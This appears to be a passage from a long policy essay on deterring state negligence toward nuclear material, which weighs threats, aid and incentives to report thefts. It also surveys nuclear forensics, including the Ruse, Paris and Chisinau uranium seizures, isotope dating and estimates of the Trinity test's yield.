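Assuming that every leak ends in an attack overstates the threat's effect. If only one in ten does, the package is worth $30 million even with *r* at 0.25, far less than its $200 million cost. But governments also have their own reasons to prevent nuclear theft, since the thieves might use the bomb at home. A government that already values the package at $100 million for its own sake would buy it under the weaker threat, which adds $120 million and brings the total above the cost. So the threat matters most to governments that were already close to buying.

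Some governments can't reduce the risk much, whatever they spend, because the people they would pay to guard the material are corrupt. The formula also suggests that these governments will be hard to influence with threats. If the package lowers the chance of a leak only from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent, it is worth $40 million to them under the stronger threat. They need outside help more than they need threats.

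Decker's proposal trades a smaller loss (*L*) for a higher probability of incurring it (*r*). If the custodian thinks it has a 50% chance of having to pay $50 billion, its expected loss is $25 billion, the same as for a 25% chance of losing $100 billion. Replacing military retaliation with a financial penalty therefore need not weaken the custodian's incentive, provided it really expects to pay.

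Allison's leniency strengthens the incentive to buy the package. Suppose the United States promises not to punish a state that bought the package but had a leak anyway. Without the package, the state faces an expected penalty of $400 million a year (2 per cent of $20 billion). With it, the state faces no penalty, so the package is worth $400 million instead of $300 million. Under the weaker threat, its value rises from $120 million to $160 million, which is still less than it costs. Leniency for careful states therefore adds to the incentive but can't make up for a threat that people don't believe. It also requires outsiders to check that the state met the standard, and nuclear states dislike showing outsiders how they guard their weapons.

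### Pressure and cooperation in Pakistan and Russia

The best-known critic of these proposals is Levi, who wrote *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* (2008) for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. He agrees that states should answer for how they handle their stockpiles. But according to CFR's summary, he thinks threatening Russia or Pakistan over lax security would probably do more harm than good, because it would give little leverage and would damage the joint work that was already making theft harder.

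The formula can show how that damage would happen. If American aid covers half the cost of the package, the government pays $100 million and buys it even when it estimates *r* at only 0.1. If the threat makes the same government reject the aid, it would have to pay the full $200 million itself and would not buy the package. The United States would have done better to offer the aid without the threat.

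Aid can be very cheap compared with the danger. The Vinca research reactor in Yugoslavia had enough highly enriched uranium for one simple bomb, and Corr puts the cost of removing the uranium and diluting part of it at about $7.5 million.

Political scientist Caitlin Talmadge is more optimistic that threats would work, even against Pakistan. Litwak quotes her view that the Pakistani government would hardly "turn a blind eye to a future A.Q. Khan" if it believed that material could be traced definitively to Pakistan and that its people and infrastructure would suffer if terrorists used the material.

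Talmadge's example is a government that knows, or could easily find out, what its own scientist is doing. Stopping him demands little of the government and removes much of the risk, so even a modest threat could be enough. Her argument is much weaker for a theft that surprises everyone in charge. The argument also depends on Pakistan expecting a response, and Khan's case gave Pakistan reason to doubt there would be one. Decker describes the consequences for Khan and Pakistan as "basically nothing". The Bush administration wanted Pakistan's help against al Qaeda and information about Khan's customers, and evidently decided not to impose sanctions.

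American policy towards Pakistan had moved away from punishment some years earlier. Sanctions in the 1990s had not stopped Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. Bush waived the sanctions after the attacks of September 2001, and the United States began a secret programme, worth about $100 million, to help Pakistan with physical security and guard training. Pakistan accepted the money but let no American experts into its nuclear sites. A Pakistani military official called such access a "red line".

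Litwak gives an example of distrust making theft easier. Pakistan moves its warheads by road, partly so that nobody can seize them in a surprise attack. Some Pakistani officials consider the United States a greater danger to the arsenal than terrorists and think a warhead is safer in a moving truck than in a known depot. That is true only if terrorists never learn the route. After American forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011 without telling the Pakistani government beforehand, Pakistani leaders demanded a written guarantee that the United States would never send a similar mission for the nuclear arsenal.

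This partly supports Levi. Pakistan does handle its weapons less safely because it fears the United States. But it fears a raid to seize them, not punishment after an attack, and it might respond to a threat of punishment by guarding the trucks better. Litwak expects that kind of effect.

The cooperation Levi wanted to protect was also limited. A 2013 American intelligence budget obtained by the Washington Post listed the security of Pakistan's weapons among the most critical gaps in American knowledge. In 2016 the Nuclear Threat Initiative ranked Pakistan last of 23 countries with weapons-usable material for its security and control measures. Pakistan's nuclear security might have been worse without the aid, but the aid did not resolve the concerns about it.

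Cooperation achieved more in Russia. Allison reports that by 2008 US-funded security upgrades were complete at 80 per cent of the sites holding Russian nuclear material and warheads. But Corr notes that Americans did not upgrade security at operational weapons sites, because Russia used those sites as platforms against the United States.

By 2016 Russia had ended the programme, and it boycotted that year's nuclear security summit in anger over Ukraine-related sanctions. A threat against careless custodians would therefore put less cooperation with Russia at risk than when Levi was writing. The threat would be no more believable, because Russia can still answer an attack with its own nuclear weapons.

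### When a custodian discovers a theft

Levi also objects that a government threatened with punishment may hide a theft. If it tells other countries at once, their police and intelligence services can help recover the material before anyone builds a bomb. But it would also be admitting to the lapse it was threatened over.

A false alarm in 2001 illustrates the value of honest reporting. Allison recounts that a month after the September attacks, a CIA agent code-named Dragonfire reported that al Qaeda had a ten-kiloton bomb from the Russian arsenal in New York. The US government secretly sent a team to search the city. If Moscow had truthfully said whether any bomb was missing, that would have been more useful than most of what a search team could do. But a Russian government that expected to be punished for losing a bomb would have had a reason to withhold that information.

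A second illustration, again with invented figures, shows when a government would do better to keep a theft quiet. The government finds that thieves have taken enough uranium for a bomb. If it keeps quiet, the chance of an attack is 50 per cent. If it reports the theft, the search lowers the chance to 45 per cent. The United States would have an 80 per cent chance of tracing the bomb if the government had kept quiet, and would be certain of the source if it had reported the theft. The chance of a response after attribution is 25 per cent, as before. An attack would also cost the government $10 billion even if nobody punished it, through lost trade and the possibility that the bomb goes off at home.

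| Penalty for the custodian | Expected loss if silent | Expected loss if it reports | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $7.0 billion | $6.75 billion | Report |
| $100 billion | $15.0 billion | $15.75 billion | Stay silent |
| $100 billion, halved for those who report | $15.0 billion | $10.1 billion | Report |

With a $100 billion penalty, for example, the loss from silence is 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.25 × $100 billion + $10 billion), or $15 billion. The loss from reporting is 0.45 × (0.25 × $100 billion + $10 billion), or $15.75 billion. The two losses are equal at a penalty of $40 billion. Below that, the government reports because it wants to avoid the attack, but above it, the government stays silent because the chance of escaping blame matters more.

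This result depends on the search having little chance of success. If reporting cut the chance of an attack from 50 per cent to 20, the government would do better to report however large the penalty was, because preventing the attack is also the surest way to avoid being punished for it. With these figures, reporting is always the better choice if it reduces the chance of an attack by more than a fifth. Levi's objection is therefore strongest when a government discovers its loss late, perhaps at a yearly inventory, when the material could be anywhere, and weaker when it finds a hole in the fence the next morning.

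In the illustration, taking only 7 per cent off the $100 billion penalty for prompt reporting makes reporting the better option. In practice the discount would have to be larger, because even if no attack follows, ministers resign after an admission and foreign governments may impose sanctions. If this cost the state $5 billion, the penalty would have to fall by slightly more than half.

A large discount for reporting a leak gives a government less reason to prevent theft. In the first illustration, with *r* at 0.25, suppose the government expects to report any leak and pay half the penalty. Reporting makes attribution certain, so the security package is worth at most 0.015 × 0.25 × $50 billion, or about $190 million. That is just under the package's cost, so the government no longer buys it, though it still would if the discount were a tenth.

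To avoid this, the discount could be limited to governments that had met Allison's standard of proper care. But then governments that had neglected their storerooms, and so were the most likely to suffer a theft, would again have no reason to report it. I expect any workable scheme would give even careless governments some credit for honesty, although this would weaken guarding. Nobody has the data needed to estimate by how much.

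Some evidence suggests that governments already fail to report losses. Decker cites an International Atomic Energy Agency figure that 80 per cent of seizures of nuclear material match no recorded theft. Her figure comes from 2006, when no official warning had explicitly threatened careless states, so such a threat cannot be the main cause. The figure also includes both governments that kept quiet and those that never noticed anything missing. A threat might encourage the second group to count their material more carefully, but it might also discourage them from looking too closely.

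President Musharraf promised to share what Pakistan learned from interrogating Khan, and the United States chose not to punish Pakistan partly to find out what Khan's network had sold. In 2013 the State Department described the network as defunct. Leniency may have helped to bring this about, although American and British intelligence had already penetrated the network and also learned a great deal from records that Libya handed over. Decker takes the same episode as evidence that governments have too little to fear. Forgiving Pakistan probably made Khan's network easier to investigate but did nothing to discourage future leaks.

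### If more bombs may be loose

The attacked state would still need the custodian's help after an explosion. If thieves took 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about two bombs by Litwak's figures, there could be a second bomb to find, and the people who can say how much is missing and who had access to it work for the government that lost it. Levi's third objection is that a government expecting retaliation will be hard to work with then.

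Baruch Fischhoff, Scott Atran and Marc Sageman took this concern further in *Mutually Assured Support* (2008). They thought a president would face overwhelming political pressure to act decisively, and that an instinctive response could cause enormous damage without achieving deterrence or justice. Under their doctrine, participating countries would commit in advance to mobilise fully in support of any member attacked, and would have to make preparations that reduce the danger of an attack.

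A supporter of Corr could reply that the United States could threaten careless states now and, if an attack came, offer to spare the source in exchange for its records. That might well be the sensible choice after an attack, but a custodian can foresee the offer as easily as the United States can. If it does, it will put *r* close to zero and spend less on guards. Levi's objection is therefore hard to reconcile with Corr's doctrine, because the better the United States is at getting help after an attack, the less careless states will fear its threat beforehand.

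### Litwak's middle course

Litwak, who favours calculated ambiguity about leakage, thinks the existing phrase "fully accountable" makes a choice unnecessary because it "straddles" expanded deterrence and a policy of not retaliating. In 2007 the Foreign Policy Research Institute similarly recommended a broad warning that was ambiguous about what the United States would do.

This is a reasonable compromise for a custodian deciding how much to spend on guards. The ambiguity lets each government form its own estimate of *r*, and in the first illustration any estimate above one in six is enough. Litwak admits that too much stress on punishment gives a state less reason to cooperate, a problem he thinks governments can manage but not solve.

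The phrase "fully accountable" works less well for a custodian that has just discovered a theft. That government has to decide within hours whether to report it, and the phrase gives it no reason to think that reporting would help. Uncertainty about the punishment can make a government more careful before a theft, but afterwards it needs to know what it would gain by reporting. The United States could keep the threat vague and still state that prompt reporting would count in a government's favour. None of the official warnings from 2002 to 2022 included that promise.

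## Tracing seized nuclear material to where it was made

When a government hides a nuclear theft or never notices it, other countries may first learn of it when customs officers find the material in a smuggler's car. *Nuclear Forensics*, a survey of the field for chemists by Keegan, Kristo and colleagues, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had confirmed 2,477 incidents involving nuclear or other radioactive material outside official control by the end of 2013. Only 16 of them involved illegal possession of highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

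Investigators who seize nuclear material before anyone uses it have an intact sample and usually its packaging. IAEA guidance sets out which results a laboratory can expect after 24 hours, one week and two months. The order of the tests varies because early results affect what the laboratory does next, but laboratories generally start with tests that leave the sample intact.

### The scene and the package

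The IAEA's *Advances in Destructive and Non-Destructive Analysis for Environmental Monitoring and Nuclear Forensics* (2003) describes a Romanian exercise that went through the first steps of tracing seized material. Police searching a house for jewellery found a strange package. They cordoned off the area, measured the radiation, checked for toxic gases, took fingerprints and emailed photographs to the nuclear regulator. The regulator's staff identified four radioactive sources and forty pellets of natural uranium, then packed them for transport with signed documents.

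The documents matter because a court will want to see the chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence at every stage. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2007), an American weapons laboratory, could examine something as large as a contaminated truck axle without breaking this chain.

Radioactive contamination complicates ordinary police work. The standard process for extracting DNA also removes the contamination, so a conventional laboratory can finish the analysis. Fingerprints would not survive cleaning, so specialists have to examine them in a nuclear facility. Pollen, dust and cloth fibres can show where a package has travelled. This evidence may identify the smugglers and their route, but it is little help in identifying who made the uranium, since smugglers can repack it anywhere.

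### Identifying the material without damaging it

Many radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays of characteristic energies, which a gamma spectrometer can measure through the wall of a container. Within hours, the laboratory knows whether the material is uranium or plutonium and roughly how enriched any uranium is. The police then know whether they have found bomb material, but gamma rays provide much less information about the rare isotopes that help identify a source. A laser can often identify the chemical compound through a glass container as well.

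The shape of seized material is sometimes enough to identify its intended use. In 2003 a European Commission laboratory in Karlsruhe, Germany, received four uranium fuel pellets from Lithuania, each with a central hole and one concave end. Keegan and colleagues report that the pellets' dimensions and enrichment fitted a Soviet-designed reactor, the RBMK-1500. The only one then operating was at Ignalina, Lithuania. The pellets dated from about the end of 1990, which was consistent with intelligence that they came from a fuel assembly stolen from Ignalina in 1992. Bomb-grade uranium, however, is often found as powder, which has no distinctive shape.

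### Isotopes, impurities and particles

For more detail, chemists usually dissolve part of the sample and put it through a mass spectrometer, which gives the atoms an electric charge and sorts them by mass. It can measure isotopes present at a few parts per billion.

The proportion of uranium-235 shows exactly how enriched the uranium is. Uranium-236 is extremely rare in nature and forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so a measurable amount shows that at least some of the uranium has been in a reactor. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on the reactor and on how long the fuel stayed in it. American scientists used this mix to trace a bottle of plutonium, found in a buried safe at the Hanford site in Washington State, to the wartime X-10 reactor in Tennessee. But the mix also depends on the fuel's original enrichment and the energy of the neutrons. If investigators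 don't know these, they can at best identify the type of reactor.

Isotopes can also rule out sources. Australian police raiding an illegal amphetamine laboratory found two uranium powders with 0.44 and 0.41 per cent uranium-235, well below the natural level. Uranium this depleted is a by-product of enrichment, and Australia has no enrichment plant, so the powders must have come from abroad.

Trace impurities come from the ore or from the chemicals and equipment used to process it. The rare earths, a group of chemically similar metals, keep roughly the same proportions when a mill turns ore into concentrate. In another Australian drug raid, in 2009, police found uranium concentrate whose rare earths, lead and strontium matched those from Mary Kathleen, a closed Australian mine. Matching impurities to a mine is much less useful for highly enriched uranium, because repeated purification removes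 most of the ore's impurities, and those that remain are more likely to show how the uranium was processed than where it was mined.

The size and shape of the particles under an electron microscope show how a plant precipitated, heated or pressed the material. Similar chemistry can still produce particles that look different. The particles seized in 2009 looked very different from a known sample from Mary Kathleen, even though the other evidence suggested they came from there. Keegan and colleagues conclude that no single signature can identify every material, so laboratories have to combine several.

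### Working out the age

Keegan and colleagues consider age perhaps the most useful signature, partly because a laboratory can calculate it without a comparison sample. Uranium-234 slowly decays to thorium-230. Purifying uranium removes the thorium, which then builds up again at a known rate. The amount of thorium therefore shows when the uranium was last purified, which may be many years after it was enriched.

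Uranium-234 has a half-life of about 245,500 years, so the fraction that decays each year is ln 2 ÷ 245,500, or 2.82 × 10⁻⁶. Over a few decades very little of the uranium-234 disappears, and very little of the new thorium decays in turn. The ratio of thorium to uranium atoms therefore rises almost in a straight line:

age ≈ (Th-230/U-234) ÷ (2.82 × 10⁻⁶ per year).

Suppose the laboratory measures a ratio of 1.13 × 10⁻⁴, or about one thorium-230 atom for every 8,850 atoms of uranium-234. The age is (1.13 × 10⁻⁴) ÷ (2.82 × 10⁻⁶), or about 40 years. At that age, treating the ratio's rise as a straight line causes an error of only about two days.

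A much bigger error arises if the plant did not remove all the thorium, because the laboratory can't tell the leftover atoms from those that formed later. Suppose a plant purifies 40-year-old uranium but leaves 5 per cent of the thorium in it. That is two years' worth of thorium, so the uranium looks two years old on the day it leaves the plant and twelve years old ten years later. Investigators could then rule out the real source, for example if the plant opened in 1995 but its uranium appears to date from 1994.

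Laboratories can check the date with a second pair of isotopes, such as uranium-235 and its decay product protactinium-231. If both pairs give the same date, leftover material is unlikely to have skewed it, since the plant would have had to leave just the right amounts of two different elements.

In one international exercise, thorium and protactinium gave dates 27 years apart for two pieces of highly enriched uranium metal. Thorium correctly gave May 2003, when the metal was cast, while protactinium gave 1976. The thorium had probably floated to the top of the molten uranium, away from the part used for the samples, while some of the protactinium stayed in the metal. A laboratory that had both results and measured the impurities could work out that the metal had probably been cast more than once.

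### The uranium seized at Ruse

On 29 May 1999, Bulgarian border officers at Ruse, on the Romanian border, searched the car of a nervous man with almost no luggage. They found a document mentioning uranium-235 and then a lead cylinder hidden inside an air compressor. The cylinder was full of yellow wax, which held a glass ampoule containing about 4 grams of fine black powder. The man said he had bought it in Moldova and failed to find a buyer in Turkey, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative news organisation.

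Bulgarian scientists identified the powder as highly enriched uranium, and a team from several American laboratories then examined it. Sidney Niemeyer and Ian Hutcheon of Livermore summarised the results in the IAEA volume.

The uranium was 72.7 per cent uranium-235 and 12.1 per cent uranium-236. From this the team inferred that it had started as reactor fuel enriched to 90 per cent and that the reactor had used up about half of the uranium-235. The percentage of uranium-235 fell by much less than half because the total amount of uranium also fell. Of every 100 uranium atoms in the fresh fuel, about 38 had split. Of the 62 left, 45 were uranium-235, or about 73 per cent. Traces of plutonium and of three fission products confirmed that a plant had reprocessed the fuel.

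The team calculated the age from seven pairs of isotopes. Two gave slightly higher ages, which is consistent with Purex, the standard reprocessing method, not fully removing some elements. The average of the other five put the last purification at 30 October 1993, give or take 25 days, so the theft must have happened after that.

The particles averaged 160 nanometres across, unusually fine for reactor fuel. Impurities made up about 600 parts per million, too much for laboratory-scale work, so the team thought a plant had processed the uranium in batches.

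The packaging pointed towards Eastern Europe:

- The wax got its colour from barium chromate, which is rare in Western Europe and the United States but common in Eastern Europe, Brazil, China and India.
- Two pieces of paper contained fibres from tree species that did not come from North America or Western Europe.
- The lead had not come from American ore, though it could have come from several European or Asian mines.

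The team could not identify the reactor. Its computer models reproduced the uranium isotopes only if the fuel had released more than 300,000 megawatt-days of heat per tonne, several times what power-station fuel normally releases. The team also had trouble getting the models to match the uranium and the plutonium at the same time. Its best guess was a research reactor. Niemeyer and Hutcheon did not name the plant that had reprocessed the fuel, or even its country. They suggested that dated records of work at reprocessing plants might identify the plant or at least eliminate many others. But the plant's government would probably hold those records and might not want to share them.

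### Paris and Chisinau

In July 2001 French police found half a gram of black powder in a van in Paris, packed in a similar ampoule, wax and lead cylinder. The seller, a known swindler, had claimed he could supply 30 kilograms. A French government laboratory analysed the powder, and Keegan and colleagues compare its results with Livermore's.

| | Ruse | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-234 | 1.176 ± 0.004% | 1.17 ± 0.02% |
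| Uranium-235 | 72.69 ± 0.03% | 72.57 ± 0.86% |
| Uranium-236 | 12.13 ± 0.02% | 12.15 ± 0.14% |
| Uranium-238 | 14.00 ± 0.03% | 14.11 ± 0.08% |
| Plutonium relative to uranium | 2.8 parts per billion | 2.2 parts per billion |
| Last purified (thorium method) | November 1993 ± 50 days | November 1994 ± 100 days |

The uranium isotopes match within the uncertainty of the measurements. Such a high level of uranium-236 is very unusual, so the two powders probably came from the same plant. The dates suggest they were separate batches. Leftover thorium could have made the Ruse powder look a year too old, but its other pairs of isotopes make that unlikely.

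A third lead cylinder turned up in June 2011, when police in Chisinau, Moldova, arrested a group trying to sell 4.4 grams of uranium to an undercover agent. FBI agents flew the sample to the United States. Moldovan officials told the Center for Public Integrity that Livermore's preliminary report described the uranium as Russian and very similar to the two earlier samples. American officials said that the isotopes and other evidence pointed to Mayak, a large nuclear complex in the Urals.

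The evidence that the material came from Mayak is weaker than the evidence linking the Ruse and Paris samples. Anyone can check the published isotope measurements for the samples, but the case for Mayak relies on unnamed officials and partly on evidence they did not describe.

The amount of missing uranium is also uncertain. Five current or former American officials said that intelligence agencies agreed thieves had taken enough for a bomb, and in all three cases the sellers said they had access to more. But analysts can't tell from a few grams of powder whether the seller has another ten kilograms. Patrick Grant of Livermore and his colleagues noted that the Bulgarian ampoule resembled those that Russian plants used to keep samples from production runs. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, said such samples would be fairly easy to steal and that he could imagine someone sweeping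 a roomful into a suitcase. If the powders were archived samples from successive runs, that would also explain why those from Ruse and Paris were a year apart in age. If so, the larger stock may never have existed, though the officials had seen intelligence that outsiders have not.

### How well laboratories do on test samples

The Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group, a network of scientists, police and regulators founded in 1996, organises exercises in which laboratories examine the same materials without knowing their history. The eighth and largest exercise ended in May 2026 and involved 27 laboratories from 26 countries and the European Commission, along with 17 police agencies, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States (PNNL, 2026). In the 2014 exercise, 16 laboratories analysed the samples, according to *Gamma spectrometry in the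 ITWG CMX-4 exercise*.

Participants in the 2026 exercise received four uranium-bearing materials from two fictional crime scenes and reported their findings after 24 hours, one week and two months. They could also examine ordinary evidence, including spent shell casings, torn tape, DNA and chinchilla hair. PNNL describes the exercise's design but gives no figures on how often the laboratories agreed.

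In the seventh exercise, Lorincik, Sihelska and colleagues took only about 14 hours to wipe dust from the necks of the sample bottles and measure the isotopes in single particles from all four samples. Laboratories usually save this technique for the later stages. In *Participation of Czech laboratories in isotopic, structural, and elemental characterization of uranium* (2024), they concluded that two powders from the fictional investigation shared a source material with metal from a licensed laboratory, while some black foil, a uranium-vanadium alloy, had come from elsewhere.

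The sixth round is the latest with published results for the whole group, reported in *Exercise Celestial Skónis* (2022). The samples included ingots of cerium and depleted uranium with a dusting of weapons-grade plutonium. PNNL (2022) reports that 20 laboratories took part, but the organisers gave the number as 22 in an abstract for an IAEA conference. The laboratories used 36 kinds of analysis between them, and nearly half could do ordinary forensic work, such as taking fingerprints, on contaminated objects. The organisers said they wanted to assess the field rather than grade individual laboratories, and PNNL's account gives no overall rate of correct answers.

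In a separate European comparison, described in *IRMM-1000a and IRMM-1000b*, a paper on two uranium reference materials, 11 laboratories tried to date uranium whose production date the organisers knew, and most succeeded. This was easier than dating seized material because the uranium contained very little leftover thorium. A government accused on the basis of a seized sample could still reasonably ask how often laboratories get harder samples wrong, and the exercises don't establish a general error rate.

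### Using seizures to find leaks

Daniel Chivers and colleagues argued in a 2008 article for the Arms Control Association that governments should use forensics to prevent an attack as well as to decide whom to punish for one. A threat of retaliation does not specify how well a state has to guard its material. The UN Security Council has required "appropriate effective" protection since 2004 but leaves each state to decide what that means, and few states would let outsiders inspect their guards and locks.

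Seized material avoids this problem, because bomb-grade uranium in a smuggler's car is proof that somebody's security has failed. If a laboratory can trace the uranium, other countries can press the state responsible to fix the fault. Chivers and colleagues suggested a public watch list of facilities that had leaked material, possibly with fines, and referral to the Security Council in serious cases. They hoped that a state caught this way would ask the IAEA to review its security. Under their proposal, states could still handle losses themselves as long as the material stayed within their borders.

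They expected resistance, especially from Russia, the source of most of the material seized by then. They thought Russia's own fear of nuclear terrorism might persuade it to cooperate. But in the Chisinau case, Moldovan police asked Russia several times for information about the suspected ringleader, a former Russian officer, and received no answer.

The Ruse uranium also shows that a warning can come many years late. A plant had last purified it in 1993, when pay and security at Russian nuclear sites had collapsed, and the police seized the third sample 18 years later. By then, American-funded upgrades may have fixed the weakness that let the uranium out. The seizure was still a reason to look for any more of the uranium.

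Seizures are also an uneven measure of security, because a state whose smugglers get caught may look worse than one that loses more material to smugglers who escape. Fines, like retaliation, could also lead governments to hide thefts. Still, tracing has a practical advantage over a threat of retaliation, because a state can act on a finding before anyone has built a bomb. If the Ignalina pellets had turned up soon after the theft, the plant could have looked for the hole in its security while its staff still remembered what had happened.

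## Collecting and reading the debris of a nuclear explosion

The laboratories that examined the Ruse uranium had the ampoule, the wax and the lead cylinder as well as the powder. A nuclear explosion would leave investigators none of these. The fireball vaporises the bomb and its packaging and mixes the vapour with soil and pieces of buildings. The explosion also creates new radioactive atoms, many of which decay within seconds, days or months. Investigators have to infer the bomb's original fuel from dust and specks of glass, and some of the evidence lasts only a few days.

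### The first signals

Instruments would detect the explosion long before anyone had collected a sample of the debris. Seismometers would record the shock, and GPS satellites carry American sensors designed to detect nuclear explosions. Within minutes the U.S. government would know the place, the time and roughly the size of the explosion.

Weapons experts would also like a record of how quickly the chain reaction developed, which would help them work out what kind of device exploded. The satellites cannot measure this. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) recommended a study of other methods. A committee of scientists and former officials wrote the review, which Congress had ordered.

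Responders at the scene could tell almost at once whether it was a full nuclear explosion, a bomb that had partly failed or a dirty bomb, because the three differ so much in damage and radiation levels, according to Philip Baxter's *The False Hope of Nuclear Forensics?* (2015). Gamma-ray and neutron detectors would then show whether the fuel was uranium or plutonium.

Radioactive evidence can take much longer to arrive than a shock wave. After North Korea's underground test in February 2013, 94 seismic stations recorded the tremor, but The National Interest reports that radioactive xenon did not reach a Japanese monitoring station until 55 days after the explosion. A bomb in a city would release its debris immediately, so investigators would not have to wait for a leak, but they would have to enter the contaminated area.

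### Collecting samples

Scientists first collected and analysed the debris of a nuclear explosion at the Trinity test, where they exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. *Weapons Radiochemistry* (Hanson and Oldham, 2021) describes how the physicist Herbert Anderson and the chemist Nathan Sugarman prepared. In May their colleagues blew up 100 tons of ordinary explosive laced with dissolved reactor fuel. About 1.5 per cent of the radioactivity landed within 150 feet, and most of the rest went into the air.

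Four hours after the Trinity explosion, Anderson's team drove a lead-lined tank towards the crater, but high radiation forced it to turn back about 100 yards from the centre. It reached the centre after 12.5 hours and collected soil through a trapdoor in its floor. The team also fired rockets attached to cables into the crater and pulled them back with soil inside. Four of the five rockets returned excellent samples, and their operators received much less radiation than the tank crews. The richest samples were pieces of green glass, later named trinitite, which covered the ground near the centre.

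On 10 August 1945, an American bomber filtered the air over British Columbia, looking for debris from the Trinity cloud after it had circled the northern hemisphere. The filters also picked up debris from the Hiroshima bomb, dropped four days earlier, which confused the search. Investigators could have the same trouble if terrorists exploded two bombs. Air sampling was still useful enough to largely replace ground sampling at later atmospheric tests. In 1949, a similar flight between Japan and Alaska gave the United States its evidence of the first Soviet test.

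Today the Army's 20th CBRNE Command, a unit for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear emergencies, would collect samples on the ground. It would plan its route using a computer model of the fallout, which is least reliable soon after an explosion. Energy Department scientists can advise the team, but their presence was optional when the National Academies committee reviewed the arrangement. The committee wanted every team to include one of these scientists, who would be responsible for choosing the samples. Drones would keep people away from the radiation, but earlier attempts to use them had run into practical problems, and no remotely operated aircraft could collect gas.

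### How the fireball sorts the elements

The choice of sample matters because the bomb's materials are unevenly mixed in the debris. As the fireball cools, elements with higher boiling points condense first, while more volatile ones stay in the vapour for longer. Droplets that form at different times therefore contain different proportions of the elements, an effect called fractionation.

Chloë Bonamici, a geochemist, mapped the bomb's residue inside small beads of Trinity glass that had solidified in the air. In *Volatility in the Trinity Fireball as Recorded in Glassy Fallout Debris* (2018), she reports that the residue was in glass that had condensed from vapour, and that glass from sand grains that had only melted showed no radioactivity. The earliest glass to condense had the most plutonium relative to uranium, because plutonium is less volatile. The beads also contained more uranium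 than the crust on the ground, so a team that collected only crust would underestimate the uranium in the bomb.

Caesium-137 is particularly misleading to measure. It is a fission product, one of the lighter atoms left when a heavy atom splits, and it is easy to detect even decades later. But most of it begins as iodine-137, which decays into xenon-137 and then into caesium. Trinity's glass solidified within seconds, while xenon-137 has a half-life of about four minutes, so much of the future caesium was still a gas at that point and drifted away.

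Isotopes of one element behave almost identically, so the fireball hardly separates them. Bonamici found the same ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in early- and late-forming glass. Hanson and Oldham describe fourteen Trinity samples whose ratios of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 were within about 3 per cent of one another. Isotope ratios are therefore the best surviving evidence of the original fuel. Dating the fuel should be much harder after an explosion, because the method compares two different elements, uranium and thorium, and soil naturally contains both.

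Analysts have to correct the isotope ratios measured in the debris to work out the fuel's original composition. The explosion uses up some isotopes and creates others, and natural uranium in soil and concrete dilutes enriched uranium from a bomb.

### Working out the yield of the Trinity test

Anderson and Sugarman wanted to know what fraction of the plutonium had fissioned, which they called the efficiency. They could calculate it from a single piece of debris:

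efficiency = *F* ÷ (*F* + *P*)

Here *F* is the number of fissions the sample represents and *P* is the number of plutonium atoms left in it. Each fission destroys one plutonium atom, so *F* + *P* is the number of plutonium atoms this share of the fuel started with. The amount of sand in the sample does not matter, because sand dilutes both quantities equally.

Chemists can't count past fissions directly, so they measure a product that forms in a known fraction of fissions and condenses at about the same stage as plutonium. Zirconium does this well, but its useful isotopes are short-lived. Zirconium-97 has a half-life of 16.75 hours, so only about a thousandth of it remains after a week, while zirconium-95 has a half-life of 64 days.

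Seventy years later, a Los Alamos team found a way to measure the vanished zirconium. Zirconium-95 and zirconium-97 end up as molybdenum-95 and molybdenum-97, which are stable, so Trinity glass should contain slightly too much of both. Hanson, Pollington and colleagues (2016), in *Measurements of extinct fission products in nuclear bomb debris*, measured this excess in five pieces. For the piece labelled 31-1, the calculation goes as follows:

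1. Ordinary molybdenum has 0.95205 atoms of molybdenum-95 for each atom of molybdenum-96. The glass had 0.95761, an excess of 0.00556.
2. A gram of the glass contained about 3.74 × 10¹⁵ atoms of molybdenum-96. Multiplying by 0.00556 gives about 2.1 × 10¹³ atoms that were once zirconium-95.
3. About 4.67 per cent of plutonium fissions produce zirconium-95, so there had been 2.1 × 10¹³ ÷ 0.0467, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ fissions per gram.
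4. The same gram had 1.72 × 10¹⁵ atoms of plutonium-239 left. The efficiency is therefore 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 17.2), or about 20.7 per cent. The published figure is 20.5.
5. The bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, which would have released about 109 kilotons if all of it had fissioned. At 20.5 per cent, the yield is 22.3 kilotons, give or take 5 per cent.

Zirconium-97 gave 22.4 kilotons for the same piece. Results across all five pieces ranged from 19.7 to 23.9 kilotons, and the team's overall figure was 22.1 ± 2.7 kilotons. One piece, from a mineral dealer, had only about a tenth as much plutonium per gram as the others but still gave about 20 kilotons, which is good evidence that dilution cancels out.

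When Hanson and colleagues estimated the yield from caesium-137 in the same five pieces, they got an average of 1.7 kilotons. An investigator who relied on that figure would have thought the bomb had almost completely failed.

Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, tried to correct for the escaping gas by counting only the caesium-137 that fission produces directly. About 0.69 per cent of fissions produce it directly, compared with the 6.36 per cent that eventually lead to it. Their four samples gave an average yield of 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons, which they knew would be too low because caesium is still more volatile than plutonium. Their correction gives yields from 9 to 16 kilotons for the five earlier pieces, so it improves the caesium method but does not make it reliable.

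The most thorough modern study, *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021), combined measurements of several isotopes in 13 samples with computer simulations and a statistical analysis.

| Assessment | Samples | Fission products used | Yield in kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Sugarman, 1945 | Soil and glass from the crater | Several short-lived ones | 18.6 |
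| Official US figure before 2021 | Reassessment of the 1945 data | Several short-lived ones | 21 |
| Hanson and colleagues, 2016 | 5 | Zirconium, through molybdenum | 22.1 ± 2.7 |
| Hanson and colleagues, 2016 | The same 5 | Caesium-137 | 1.7 |
| Selby and colleagues, 2021 | 13 | Several, including zirconium | 24.8 ± 2 |
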